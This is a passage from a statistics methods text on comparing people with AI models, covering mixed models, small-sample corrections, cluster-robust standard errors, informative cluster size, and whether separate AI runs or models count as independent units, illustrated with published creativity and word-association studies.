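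The earlier t is uncertain, and probably too high if journals prefer significant results. Murayama and colleagues suggest planning from the lower end of its 60 percent confidence interval. For a published t of 2.40 with 60 degrees of freedom, the lower end is 1.56, and planning from that value requires more than twice as many people as planning from 2.40 does. They also found that, of 135 papers in *Psychological Science* that relied mainly on mixed models, only 4.4 percent included a proper power analysis that allowed for dependence.

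In a human-AI study, another run of a model is usually much cheaper than another person, so a researcher may collect more AI runs than people. With unequal groups, the variance becomes (τ² + σ²/m) × (1/n_H + 1/n_A). If the researcher keeps 20 people and raises the number of AI runs from 20 to 200, the standard error falls from 0.180 to 0.134. More runs could not bring it below 0.127, the standard error with 40 people and 40 runs, because the uncertainty about the 20 people remains. The gain also depends on whether separate runs of one model are the right units to count.

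## Regressions on all scores that allow for dependence

Mixed models and cluster-robust standard errors use every score and allow for dependence. If everyone gives the same number of scores and group is the only predictor, they add little to a t-test on per-person averages. They are more useful when the questions differ in ways that matter, when researchers want to know how much people vary, or when each answer is scored only as right or wrong.

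### Inside the mixed model

A mixed model divides each score into an intercept, a group effect, a person term θ and a residual ε. In the small table of two people and two runs, run R1 scored 5 on item 1. The intercept is 3.0 and the group effect is 1.0, which leaves 1.0 to divide between θ and ε. R1's average is half a point above the AI mean, but the model estimates θ as only 0.25 because some of that half point is probably luck. The remaining 0.75 is ε.

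This split depends on τ² and σ². Nobody can observe the person terms directly, but under the model two scores from the same person have a covariance of τ² and scores from different people have a covariance of zero. The software can therefore calculate how well any pair of variances fits the data, and it searches for the best pair. *Fitting linear mixed-effects models using lme4* (Bates, Mächler and colleagues, 2014) describes how the lme4 package does this. With one random intercept, the package searches only over the ratio of τ to σ, because it can calculate the best values of everything else directly from that ratio.

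Unlike REML, the default in lme4, plain maximum likelihood doesn't account for the group means being estimated. *Restricted maximum likelihood estimation in generalized linear mixed models* (2024) explains that this can bias the variance estimates heavily towards zero when there are few clusters. In balanced data, maximum likelihood makes the estimated variance of the averages 5 percent too small with 20 people and 20 runs, and a third too small with three of each.

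The model estimates each person's θ by multiplying the difference between their average and the group mean by the reliability of that average. In the running example the reliability is 0.77, so someone who averages one point above the group mean gets an estimate of 0.77. With two answers per person instead of ten, the estimate would be 0.40. Statisticians call this shrinkage or partial pooling. Bloom and colleagues count it as an advantage of mixed models because it can improve predictions.

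Analysts should not run a t-test on the shrunken estimates, because shrinkage pulls people within each group closer together but leaves the difference between the groups unchanged. In the running example, this would raise t from 1.66 to 2.16 and lower the p-value from 0.10 to 0.04.

The usual model also has a single τ² for people and AI runs, which can make its standard error wrong when runs outnumber people. Suppose 20 people vary as in the running example, while 200 runs of a model differ only through the scatter of their answers. The averages then have a variance of 0.325 among people and 0.075 among runs. The mixed model pools these variances, giving most weight to the runs, so its standard error is 0.073, compared with 0.129 for Welch's test. If people and AI had the same true mean, the difference would still be statistically significant in the mixed model about 26 percent of the time.

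*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) compared performance in games such as rock-paper-scissors. It used one random-intercept variance for 172 people and 1,700 LLM sessions, so its standard errors for human-AI differences are too small if the people varied more than the LLM sessions did. Estimating a separate variance, τ², for each group avoids this problem.

### Degrees of freedom

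The lme4 package prints a t statistic without a p-value, because the statistic generally has no exact degrees of freedom unless the data are balanced. Analysts usually add a package that approximates the degrees of freedom.

Satterthwaite's method starts from how uncertain the squared standard error is. An ordinary sample variance V with d degrees of freedom has a sampling variance of 2V²/d. Solving for d gives

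df = 2V² / Var(estimated V)

where V is now the squared standard error of β1. The more uncertain the estimate of V, the fewer the degrees of freedom. In the running example the answer is 38, as in the t-test. Welch's formula applies the same idea to two separately estimated variances.

The Kenward-Roger method also corrects the standard error. The usual formula treats the estimated variances as if they were the true ones, so the standard error it gives can be too small, as *A studentized permutation test for the treatment effect in individual participant data* (2025) explains. For a single coefficient such as β1, Kenward-Roger and Satterthwaite give the same degrees of freedom, but *Comparing denominator degrees of freedom approximations for the generalized linear mixed model* notes that the larger standard error makes the Kenward-Roger test more conservative.

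These corrections matter most when there are few clusters. Kahan, Forbes and colleagues (2016), in *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials*, simulated trials in which every patient in a cluster received the same treatment, which had no effect. With six clusters, uncorrected mixed models gave false positives about 8.5 percent of the time. Tests on cluster averages and mixed models with Satterthwaite's correction gave them less than 5.2 percent of the time.

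Kahan and colleagues also reanalysed a blood transfusion trial with 936 patients in six clusters. Every analysis estimated the same difference, 0.7 fewer units of blood per patient.

| Analysis | 95 percent confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring clusters | −1.1 to −0.4 | <0.001 |
| Mixed model, uncorrected | −1.2 to −0.2 | 0.01 |
| Mixed model, Satterthwaite | −1.4 to 0.0 | 0.04 |
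| Cluster averages | −1.6 to 0.3 | 0.12 |

The estimated intraclass correlation (ICC) was only 0.01, but it still mattered because each cluster had about 156 patients. Of the 100 published trials in their review, 67 used mixed models or generalized estimating equations, and none of those 67 reported a small-sample correction. A paper that reports a mixed model with few people or runs should therefore state how it calculated the p-value.

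The corrections also have limits. *Inference for the treatment effect in staircase designs with continuous outcomes* simulated trials in which clusters switch treatment at different times. With four clusters, neither method fully restored 95 percent coverage for one common model. In a more complex model with ten or fewer clusters, Kenward-Roger was so conservative that it lost power and almost never produced a false positive.

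### Cluster-robust standard errors

Written as a formula, the cluster-robust standard error combines the squared totals of each person's residuals:

SE² = Σ(human totals²)/N_H² + Σ(AI totals²)/N_A²

Here N_H and N_A are the numbers of scores in the two groups. In the small table, the residuals for each person and each run add up to 1 or −1, and each group has four scores, so SE² is 2/16 + 2/16 = 0.25 and the standard error is 0.5.

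*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same calculation for tests of AI models in which several questions share a reading passage. On one reading test, the clustered standard error was three times the naive one.

In balanced data the connection with averages is exact. A person's total is m times the distance between that person's average and the group mean, and a group of n people has nm scores. The m cancels, leaving for each group

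(n − 1)/n × s²/n

where s² is the variance of the averages. Welch's test uses s²/n, so the basic cluster-robust standard error is smaller by a factor of √((n − 1)/n) when the groups are equally large. With 20 people and 20 runs the factor is 0.975, and with two of each it is 0.71.

The shortfall arises because the group mean depends on everyone in the group. Someone with unusually high scores pulls the mean up, which makes that person's own residuals too small. Pustejovsky and Tipton (2016), in *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing*, compare several corrections:

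- CR0 is the basic formula. It gives 0.176 in the running example, compared with 0.180 for the t-test.
- CR1 multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the total number of clusters, and gives 0.178. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, describe a close variant as by far the most widely used version.
- CR2 adjusts each cluster's residuals for their effect on the fitted means. In a balanced comparison this replaces (n − 1)/n with 1, so it gives exactly 0.180.
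- CR3 makes a larger adjustment, similar to leaving out one cluster at a time, and tends to overcorrect.

Pustejovsky and Tipton recommend CR2 with Satterthwaite degrees of freedom, which reproduces Student's t-test when the data are balanced and the groups are the same size.

The table shows the false positive rate of a nominal 5 percent test in balanced data, calculated for normal averages with equal variances.

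| Clusters in each group | CR0, normal distribution | CR1, t with G − 1 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 12% |
| 3 | 18% | 8% |
| 5 | 12% | 7% |
| 10 | 8% | 6% |
| 20 | 6% | 5% |

Simulation results are consistent with the CR0 column. *On the Use of Design-Based Simulations* (2026) found a rate of 29.6 percent for a cluster-robust test with four clusters in all. Kahan and colleagues found a rate of 18.5 percent with six clusters for uncorrected generalized estimating equations, which reduce to CR0 in balanced data.

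Pesaran and Xie (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections*, prove that in a two-group comparison the bias depends on the number of clusters in each group, so more clusters in one group cannot make up for too few in the other. If a study compared 500 people with three AI models and treated each model as a cluster, CR1 would give false positives about 25 percent of the time, assuming that models vary as much as people. If there were only one AI cluster, its residuals would add up to zero, so the AI group would contribute nothing to the standard error.

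Unequal cluster sizes can make the bias much worse. Pesaran and Xie give an example of a group with ten clusters, nine with 20 observations and one with 200. With a correlation of 0.3 within every cluster, the basic estimate of the group's variance is on average 65 percent too low.

Generalized estimating equations extend cluster-robust standard errors to right-or-wrong scores and counts. The analyst's proposed correlation pattern affects how much weight the scores receive. These models need the same small-sample corrections.

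An advantage of cluster-robust methods over the usual mixed model is that they allow people to vary more than AI runs, and some people's answers to be more alike than others', because each person contributes their own total. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, shows that a random intercept and a clustered standard error allow for the same dependence if every pair of scores in a cluster has the same covariance. He suggests treating a disagreement between the two as a sign that this assumption is wrong.

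Some researchers report both a mixed model and an ordinary regression with clustered standard errors. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect judgments by 12 LLMs, did this, clustering by item in the regression. The effects had the same signs and the same pattern of significance in both models, so the signs and significance did not depend on the random terms.

### What the individual scores add

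Regressions on all scores can include predictors that change from answer to answer. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) asked people and LLMs to judge the truth of "if" sentences. Some were "biscuit" conditionals such as "there are biscuits on the table if you want some", where the biscuits are there whether or not anyone wants them. In a mixed model, the wording of the prompt affected people and LLMs differently. Averaging each participant's scores across all prompts would have hidden this difference.

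Besides averaging, another simple alternative is to fit a separate regression to each person's scores and then test the slopes, as McNabb and Murayama describe. A researcher could use a t-test to compare how strongly question length affects the scores of people and AI runs, with one slope per person or run. This works best when each person or run answers enough questions to give a reasonably precise slope.

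If people react differently to question length, a mixed model should normally include a random slope for length for each person as well as a random intercept, written in lme4 as (1 + length | person). Without the random slope, the model fits a single effect of length for everyone in a group, and the standard error for that effect can be far too small. McNabb and Murayama cite earlier research warning that the resulting false positive rates can be catastrophically high.

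A mixed model's estimates of how much people differ can be findings in themselves. *Generics in science communication* (2026) analysed 8,618 ratings of 18 scientific claims by 532 participants. Its predictors alone explained 8 percent of the variance in ratings of how widely a claim applies, and the model explained 33 percent when it included differences between participants and between claims. Reporting only the group means would leave out most of what the model could explain.

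### Right-or-wrong scores

For scores of 0 and 1, a logistic mixed model predicts the log-odds of a correct answer:

log-odds of a correct answer = β0 + β1 × AI_i + θ_i

The logistic model has no separate ε, because the probability of a correct answer already determines how much right-or-wrong scores vary. The exponential of β1 is an odds ratio, the odds of a correct AI answer divided by the odds of a correct human answer. This odds ratio is called conditional because it holds θ fixed, so it compares a person and an AI run that are equally far above or below the middle of their own groups. The marginal, or population, odds ratio instead compares the overall proportion of correct answers in each group.

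The two differ because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. A one-unit rise in log-odds adds 23 percentage points for someone at 50 percent, but only 3 for someone at 95 percent. When people vary widely, many are near the ends of the scale, where the same change in log-odds changes their accuracy little. The difference between the group proportions is therefore smaller than the difference between typical members.

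*Estimation of logistic regression parameters for complex survey data* (2023) gives an approximate conversion:

marginal β = conditional β / √(1 + 0.346 × τ²)

Suppose τ² is 3 on the log-odds scale and the conditional odds ratio is 2.7. Dividing its logarithm, 0.99, by the square root, 1.43, gives a marginal log-odds ratio of 0.70, or an odds ratio of about 2.0. With a τ² of 1, the marginal odds ratio would be about 2.35.

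If the typical person in this example has a 50 percent chance of being right, the typical AI run has a 73 percent chance. But across all people and runs, about 50 and 67 percent of answers are right, respectively. A reader who mistakes the conditional odds ratio for the population odds ratio would expect a gap of 23 percentage points instead of 17.

*Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome* explains that the discrepancy grows with the ICC and is zero if the true effect is zero. *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026) also makes the second point. This suggests that the choice affects the size of a reported gap but not whether a gap exists.

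In a human-AI comparison, that reassurance holds only if the two groups vary equally. Suppose the typical person is right 80 percent of the time and τ² is 3 among people, while every AI run has a 73 percent chance of being right. People's overall accuracy is then also about 73 percent, even though the typical person does better than the typical run. A logistic mixed model with a separate τ² for each group could correctly show a difference here, and a t-test on percentages could correctly show none.

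To compare overall accuracy, researchers can use generalized estimating equations, which *Marginally Interpretable Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2016) describes as the usual way to model the marginal mean, or each person's percentage correct. A logistic mixed model is better for predicting how a particular person will do on a particular question.

### When the model does not fit properly

Mixed models sometimes fail in ways that a t-test cannot. The most common failure in McNabb and Murayama's simulations was a singular fit, which in the simplest model means the software estimates τ² as exactly zero. This happens when people's averages vary no more than the scatter of their answers would produce by chance. With few clusters, singular fits occurred in over 20 percent of simulated data sets at an ICC of 0.1 but less than 0.7 percent at an ICC of 0.5, even though every model was correctly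 specified.

By the same logic, a singular fit would almost never occur in the running example, with 20 people, 20 runs and an ICC of 0.25. If the ICC were 0.01, it would occur about 37 percent of the time.

Runs of one LLM can be similar enough to cause singular fits. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested how well LLMs recognise the source of earlier information, reports a singular fit for a measure of how well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, with an estimated variance between runs of about zero.

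Scores can be dependent even when a mixed model's fit is singular. Mandujano Reyes simulated right-or-wrong scores with weak dependence within clusters, but a random-intercept model estimated the variance between clusters as zero, which in effect made it an ordinary regression.

The analyst must then decide whether to keep the random term. Removing terms with near-zero variance simplifies a model and can increase power. Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno (2025), in *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs*, recommend starting with a minimal set of essential random terms. McNabb and Murayama warn that if the variation is real, removing its term makes standard errors too small and raises the false positive rate. Choosing the random terms before seeing the data at least prevents researchers from picking the version that gives a significant result.

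Bloom and colleagues reply that the problem of singular fits comes from maximum likelihood rather than mixed models themselves. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different values of τ are before seeing the data. It then averages over the values that remain plausible instead of choosing the best one, so it still works when the best value is zero. Packages such as brms accept nearly the same model formulas as lme4.

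Other work supports this reply. *Confronting Quasi-Separation in Logistic Mixed Effects for Linguistic Data* (2016) cites simulations in which well-specified Bayesian logistic models were up to 82 times more likely to converge (that is, the fitting procedure settled on an answer). When both methods work, their results can agree closely. *Parsimonious Mixed Models* (2015) reanalysed a psychology experiment with lme4 and a Bayesian model and found nearly identical fixed effects.

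A Bayesian model still needs enough people to estimate how much people vary. With three people and three runs, the data contain little information about τ, so the width of the interval for the human-AI difference depends heavily on the prior. Researchers should then show how the result changes under other reasonable priors. If the data are balanced and they only want to know the average gap, a t-test on the averages avoids both the prior and the singular fit.

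## When people give different numbers of answers

In the simplest design, the t-test on averages and the mixed model agree because everyone gives the same number of scores. But real participants skip questions, run out of time or list as many ideas as they can think of. The two analyses then weight people differently, so they can disagree about the size of the human-AI gap and even its direction.

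### Three human averages from one data set

Suppose the 20 people in the running example still give 200 answers in total, but ten of them give 2 answers each and average 6 on a scale from 1 to 10. The other ten give 18 each and average 4. The AI runs all give the same number of answers and average 4.6, so weighting doesn't change their mean. The variances are still τ² = 0.25 and σ² = 0.75.

| Analysis | Weight of a person with 2 answers | Weight of a person with 18 answers | Human mean | Human lead over AI |
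|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-test on averages | 1 | 1 | 5.00 | +0.40 |
| Naive regression | 2 | 18 | 4.20 | −0.40 |
| Mixed model | 1.6 | 3.4 | 4.64 | +0.04 |

From the same data, a researcher could report that people are ahead of AI, behind it or about level with it.

The t-test weights every person equally, while the naive regression weights every answer equally, so in the regression someone with 18 answers counts nine times as much as someone with two. Cluster-robust standard errors correct the uncertainty of the regression's estimate but leave the estimate at −0.40.

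The mixed model weights person i by

w_i = 1 / (τ² + σ²/m_i)

where m_i is the number of answers from that person. The denominator is the variance of the person's average, which is 0.625 with two answers and 0.292 with 18. Because that variance can't fall below τ², a person with 18 answers counts only about 2.1 times as much as a person with two.

These are the best weights if the number of answers is unrelated to the scores. The human mean would then have a standard error of 0.141 in the mixed model, compared with 0.151 when each person counts equally and 0.156 when each answer counts equally. But if the number of answers is related to the scores, the mixed model's estimate depends on the ICC. In the next table, only the ICC changes, while everyone's average score stays the same and the total variance stays at 1.

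| ICC | Human mean in the mixed model | Human lead over AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.20 | −0.40 |
| 0.05 | 4.33 | −0.27 |
| 0.10 | 4.43 | −0.17 |
| 0.25 | 4.64 | +0.04 |
| 0.50 | 4.83 | +0.23 |
| 1 | 5.00 | +0.40 |

The mixed model weights answers equally at an ICC of 0 and people equally at an ICC of 1. In between, it estimates a blend of the two that few researchers would set out to study. The software must also estimate τ² from the data, and two sets of people who score two points apart would push that estimate well above 0.25. With a τ² of 1.25, for example, the human lead would be 0.29.

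### When the number of answers is related to quality

The human averages differ in this example because the people who answered most also scored lowest. The size of the difference follows from the covariance between the number of answers and the average score:

mean over answers − mean over people = Cov(m_i, ȳ_i) / (mean of m_i)

Here the covariance is −8 and the mean number of answers is 10, so the mean over answers is 0.8 lower than the mean over people. If the covariance is zero, the two means are equal. Blette, Kahan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Informative Cluster Size in Cluster Randomized Trials*, derive the same relation for treatment effects in trials that assign whole clusters, such as hospitals, to a treatment. Statisticians call cluster size informative when it is related to the cluster's outcomes or to the treatment effect.

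In a human-AI study the cluster is a person, and the number of answers each person gives could be informative about their scores for many reasons. Careful people may finish fewer tasks in an hour, in which case those who answer most will tend to score lower. But people who find the questions easy may keep going for longer, which has the opposite effect. People may also skip hard questions, which raises their average, and reweighting people can't correct for that. The analyst would have to compare people and AI on the same questions or include question difficulty in the model.

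Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, give an invented example with three clusters of 10 patients and three of 100. The treatment effect is 5 in the small clusters and 1 in the large ones, so it averages 1.4 over patients and 3 over clusters. A mixed model gives biased estimates of both averages because it weights the clusters differently from either one, and a larger sample does not remove the bias.

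Human-AI comparisons are more exposed to this problem than randomised trials are. In a trial, random assignment gives both arms a similar mix of cluster sizes. If larger clusters have higher scores but the treatment works equally well in every cluster, the difference in means is therefore the same over patients and over clusters. Researchers can't randomly assign participants to be human or AI. When people give varying numbers of answers and the AI gives a fixed number, a relation between number and quality among the people alone is enough to make the human-AI gap over answers differ from the gap over people.

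The choice of weights can also decide whether a result is significant. For one trial, *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* reports an odds ratio of 1.38 (p = 0.17) for the average over clusters. Independence estimating equations, which weight every participant equally, gave 1.65 (p = 0.04) for the average over participants. Generalized estimating equations that assumed the same correlation between any two participants in a cluster, and so used weights like a mixed model's, gave 1.57 (p = 0.06).

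A simple check is to plot each person's average against the number of answers they gave. Blette and colleagues also offer formal tests of whether the average effect over participants differs from the average over clusters. With only 20 people, such a test could easily miss a relation strong enough to matter, so a non-significant result is a weak reason to trust the mixed model's weights. Kahan and colleagues would use a mixed model only with a strong reason, before seeing the data, to believe that cluster size is uninformative.

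### Choosing the estimand first

The mean over people and the mean over answers are both legitimate quantities to estimate. Su and Ding (2021), in *Model-assisted analyses of cluster-randomized experiments*, describe the choice as one between two populations, the individual units and the clusters. *Inference for Cluster Randomized Experiments with Non-ignorable Cluster Sizes* (2022) has an example in which four fifths of a state's students gain 1 point from a programme and the rest lose 2. The average student gains 0.4. But if the students who lose attend small schools that make up half of all schools, the average school loses 0.5.

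Kahan and colleagues recommend choosing the estimand when designing the study, and show that it can differ between outcomes in the same trial. In their example, hospitals try to improve emergency abdominal surgery. For deaths within 90 days, they want the average over patients, because the aim is to save lives. For whether a senior surgeon is present, they suggest the average over hospitals, because this outcome measures whether hospitals have changed their practice.

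A psychologist who asks whether people reason better than a model wants the mean over people, so that each person counts equally no matter how many answers they give. A company that buys labels from freelancers and is considering replacing all of them with AI may want the mean over answers. If a few freelancers supply most of the labels, the quality of their work largely determines the quality of the data set.

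Both an analysis of averages and a regression on all scores can estimate either estimand. The table adapts recommendations by Kahan and colleagues.

| Estimand | Starting from per-person averages | Starting from all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over people | Welch's t-test | Regression that weights each score by 1/m_i, with cluster-robust standard errors |
| Mean over answers | Regression that weights each average by m_i, with robust standard errors | Unweighted regression with cluster-robust standard errors |

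Within each row, the two analyses give the same estimate of the gap. Welch's t-test needs no change when the numbers of answers differ, because the spread of the averages already includes the extra noise from people who gave few answers. The regressions need the small-sample corrections described earlier, especially when a few people supply most of the answers. In the example above, ten of the 20 people supply 90 percent of the answers, so the mean over answers depends mostly on those ten.

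A mean over people can still describe them poorly. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide whether an LLM can replace the people who label data. They warn that a human mean may disproportionately reflect those who contributed the most labels. They also give an example in which an LLM scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The LLM beats the human mean of 60 but only one of the three people. Counting people equally prevents the most active person from dominating the mean, but one very low score can still pull it down.

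Their test therefore compares the LLM with each person separately and reports the share of people it significantly outperforms, which is one third in this example. Unequal numbers of answers still affect that share, because it is harder to show a significant difference from someone who answered only a few questions. For comparing LLMs with one another, Calderon and colleagues prefer a measure that does not depend on significance. They calculate the proportion of items on which the LLM did at least as well as each person, then average these proportions, weighting each person equally.

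Another option is to compare people and AI at the same number of answers. In *Saturation in G*, Lee, Harhay and Li (2026) propose something similar for trials with informative cluster sizes. They add cluster size and its interaction with the treatment to the regression. They then use it to predict every cluster's outcome with and without the treatment, and average the predictions with weights that match the estimand. They prove that with suitable weights this gives the right answer in large samples, even if the true relation with cluster size is not linear.

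The proof relies on random assignment, so it does not apply when comparing people with AI. In that comparison, adjusting for the number of answers changes the question to how large the gap would be if people and AI gave the same number of answers. If every AI run gives the same number, the data also cannot be used to estimate how AI scores change with that number.

### Mean and maximum scores in a creativity test

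In *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, Koivisto and Grassini (2023) dealt with this problem by varying how many ideas they requested from chatbots. They gave the Alternative Uses Task to 256 people and three chatbots (ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4 and Copy.Ai). All three chatbots have long been superseded, so the study is now useful for its method rather than as evidence about current AI.

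Koivisto and Grassini gave people 30 seconds to list creative uses for each of four objects: a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. They told people that quality mattered more than quantity. People typically gave three ideas per object. Without a limit, ChatGPT 3.5 always gave ten and ChatGPT 4 gave seven or eight. The researchers ran 11 sessions with each chatbot and treated each session as a participant. They set the number of ideas in each session so that the distribution resembled the human one, asking for three ideas in four sessions, two in two sessions, four in two sessions, and one, five and six in one session each. They also limited each idea to three words, because people's answers were short.

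Koivisto and Grassini scored every idea in two ways. A program measured its distance in meaning from the object's name, on a scale from 0 to 2, and six people who did not know that some ideas came from AI rated its creativity from 1 to 5. For each person or session and each object, the researchers then calculated the mean and maximum scores. They analysed these summaries in mixed models with a random intercept for the person or session and the number of ideas as an additional predictor.

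| Summary | AI lead (95 percent confidence interval) | p-value | Change per additional idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance in meaning | 0.049 (0.030 to 0.069) | <0.001 | −0.012 |
| Maximum distance in meaning | 0.027 (0.010 to 0.044) | 0.003 | +0.011 |
| Mean creativity rating | 0.453 (0.292 to 0.614) | <0.001 | −0.088 |
| Maximum creativity rating | 0.403 (0.226 to 0.581) | <0.001 | +0.139 |

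AI was ahead on all four measures. Participants with more ideas had lower mean scores but higher maximum scores. A longer list may include more ordinary ideas, which pull down its mean. The maximum tends to rise with the length of the list even if the ideas are no better on average, because each additional idea is another chance of a high score. If scores are independent and normally distributed, the best score is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean for three ideas and 1.54 for ten.

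Without the limits, the chatbots' longer lists would have given them an advantage in maximum scores. In the creativity ratings, going from three ideas to six raised the maximum by about 0.42, slightly more than the AI lead over humans.

The adjustment for the number of ideas assumes that one extra idea has the same effect in both groups. This is questionable because people decided how many ideas to give, while the chatbots followed instructions. A person who lists only one use in 30 seconds may be unusually selective or may have run out of ideas. The length of a chatbot's list depends mainly on the prompt, so it doesn't indicate either.

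In *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) matched the numbers of ideas more closely. They counted the valid ideas from each of 151 people and asked GPT-4 for the same number in a paired session. People averaged 6.9 ideas per object and GPT-4 averaged 7.0, and GPT-4's ideas had a higher average originality score for both objects. Such matching prevents either group from gaining an advantage in maximum scores by giving more ideas, but it doesn't settle whether a long list should count more than a short one.

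Koivisto and Grassini's title refers to the best scores. For each object and each type of score, they compared the highest-scoring human answer with the highest-scoring chatbot answer, and the human answer won in six of eight comparisons. But they had 256 people and only 33 chatbot sessions. If both groups came from the same normal distribution, the best of 256 would on average be about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 33 about 2.1. The larger human sample could therefore explain part of the human advantage, as could the wider spread of human scores.

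### More time and new instructions

Carolus, Koch and Feng (2025), in *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, suspected that 30 seconds was too short for people to think and type. In the first of two studies, they repeated the original test with 50 people and 33 chatbot sessions. Another 50 people had two minutes per object, with instructions to give as many ideas as possible and to treat quality and quantity as equally important. The researchers compared this group with 60 chatbot sessions that received the new instructions. The chatbots were the same three plus Google's Bard, which had produced no usable answers to the original prompt. These versions are also long superseded.

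| Summary | AI lead with the original method | AI lead with more time and new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | Significant | Significant |
| Maximum score | Significant | Not significant |

For both distance in meaning and creativity ratings, people's maximum scores rose under the new conditions, while the chatbots' did not change significantly. A lead that is significant in one condition but not in another doesn't by itself show that the lead shrank. Carolus and colleagues also tested the change in the lead directly, and it was significant for maximum scores (p = 0.025 for distance in meaning and p < 0.001 for the ratings). For mean scores, the p-values were 0.18 and 0.24, so there is no clear evidence that the average gap changed.

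The study can't separate the effect of more time from the effect of the new instructions, because both changed together. It also adjusted for the number of ideas with a straight line, but the maximum should rise quickly over the first few ideas and more slowly after that. The ratings are less reliable than the distances because the raters often disagreed.

The top scores in this study were close. The highest distance was 1.11 for people and 1.20 for AI, and both groups reached the top rating of 5. The groups were also similar in size, with 100 people and 93 chatbot sessions. This fits the idea that the larger human sample favoured people in the earlier comparison, though the conditions and chatbots had also changed.

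An analyst can summarise each person's answers by their average or their maximum score, and a t-test is equally valid on either. An ordinary regression on all the individual scores can't replace the test on maximums, because it estimates the mean score rather than the quality of each person's best idea. Someone who has to read every answer will care about the mean, but an advertising agency that will use only one slogan will care more about the maximum. The agency may also not want to limit AI to three ideas. Koivisto and Grassini acknowledge that their limits deliberately held the chatbots back. Comparing equal numbers of ideas measures their quality, while allowing equal time would also credit AI for producing more ideas.

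## What counts as one unit on the AI side

Most of the calculations so far have treated one AI run as the counterpart of one person. Koivisto and Grassini likewise counted each chatbot session as a participant. But runs of one model share their training, so whether they can be treated like people in the analysis depends on the research question.

### Three questions about one table

In their second study, Carolus and colleagues used the Remote Associates Task. Participants see three cue words, such as "flake", "mobile" and "cone", and look for one word that goes with all of them, here "snow". Fifty people had 15 seconds for each of 30 items. The four chatbots from the first study took the same test in ten sessions each. The results table is unusually useful because it lists each chatbot separately.

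| Group | People or sessions | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 13.24 | 6.22 |
| Bard | 10 | 3.90 | 3.81 |
| CopyAI | 10 | 20.40 | 4.65 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 10 | 23.60 | 0.97 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 10 | 24.20 | 0.42 |
| All AI sessions | 40 | 18.03 | 8.89 |

A t-test on the 50 people and 40 sessions gave t(88) = 3.00 and p = .004, and Carolus and colleagues concluded that AI chatbots scored higher than people. Readers could take that conclusion in three ways:

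- A particular chatbot, such as ChatGPT 4, beats the average person. Its score would vary a little if it took the test again, so its runs are the replicates.
- AI models in general beat the average person. Other models would have given other results, so the models are the replicates.
- A particular chatbot would stand out if it were a person. This compares one case with the whole spread of human scores.

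The published means and standard deviations are enough to test all three. The top row of the next table comes from the paper, and the other rows are calculated from its figures.

| Comparison | AI units | t | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions against people (published) | 40 sessions | 3.00 | 88 | .004 |
| ChatGPT 4 against the average person | 10 runs | 12.3 | 51 | <0.001 |
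| Chatbots in general against the average person | 4 chatbots | 0.98 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| ChatGPT 4 as one case among people | 1 case | 1.74 | 49 | 0.09 |

ChatGPT 4 clearly beats the average person, with a 95 percent confidence interval for its lead of about 9 to 13 points. For chatbots in general, the estimated lead is 4.8 points, but the interval runs from about −10 to 20. The four chatbots differ so much that they provide almost no evidence about others.

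The published test does not quite fit any of these questions, or the more modest question of whether the average of these four chatbots is above the human average. For that question, the differences between chatbots are not random error, so the AI side of the standard error should include only the variation between sessions of the same chatbot, which would give t = 4.8. The published test also counts the differences between chatbots as error, but then divides by 40 as if each session came from a different chatbot. Its standard error is therefore too large for a conclusion about these four chatbots and far too small for one about chatbots in general.

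### Runs as replicates

Runs of one model differ because the software picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Even at a temperature of zero, where the model should always pick the most likely word, small differences in how the hardware calculates can change the output. People differ in vocabulary, experience, alertness and typing speed. On a test with fixed answers, a model that has learned a word association will usually produce it in every run.

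ChatGPT 4 is an extreme case of low variation between sessions, with a variance about 1/220 of that among people. Its mean of 24.20 and standard deviation of 0.42 fit only one set of whole-number scores, eight sessions with 24 points and two with 25. Bard and CopyAI were much less consistent, so low variation between sessions is common but not guaranteed.

Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review first posted in 2025, argues that an LLM fits neither of the standard statistical roles, a single participant whose repeated answers can simply be averaged or a population in which each run is a separate individual. Lin grants that fresh runs with the same prompt and settings may be independent draws from that model's distribution of outputs. Treating 1,000 such draws as 1,000 participants is still a mistake, because they all share the same parameters and training.

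When many people guess a quantity, their errors partly cancel, so the average is often better than most individual guesses. In an experiment that Lin cites, LLM agents did not reproduce this "wisdom of crowds" because their errors were not independent. More runs of a model give a more precise estimate of what it tends to answer, including any error it tends to make.

Lin's argument rules out treating runs as a sample of AI in general, but it does not rule out using them as replicates when the claim is about one named model under stated settings. In that case, the model's training is part of what the researcher is studying and should be the same in every run. The claim covers only that model version, prompt and temperature.

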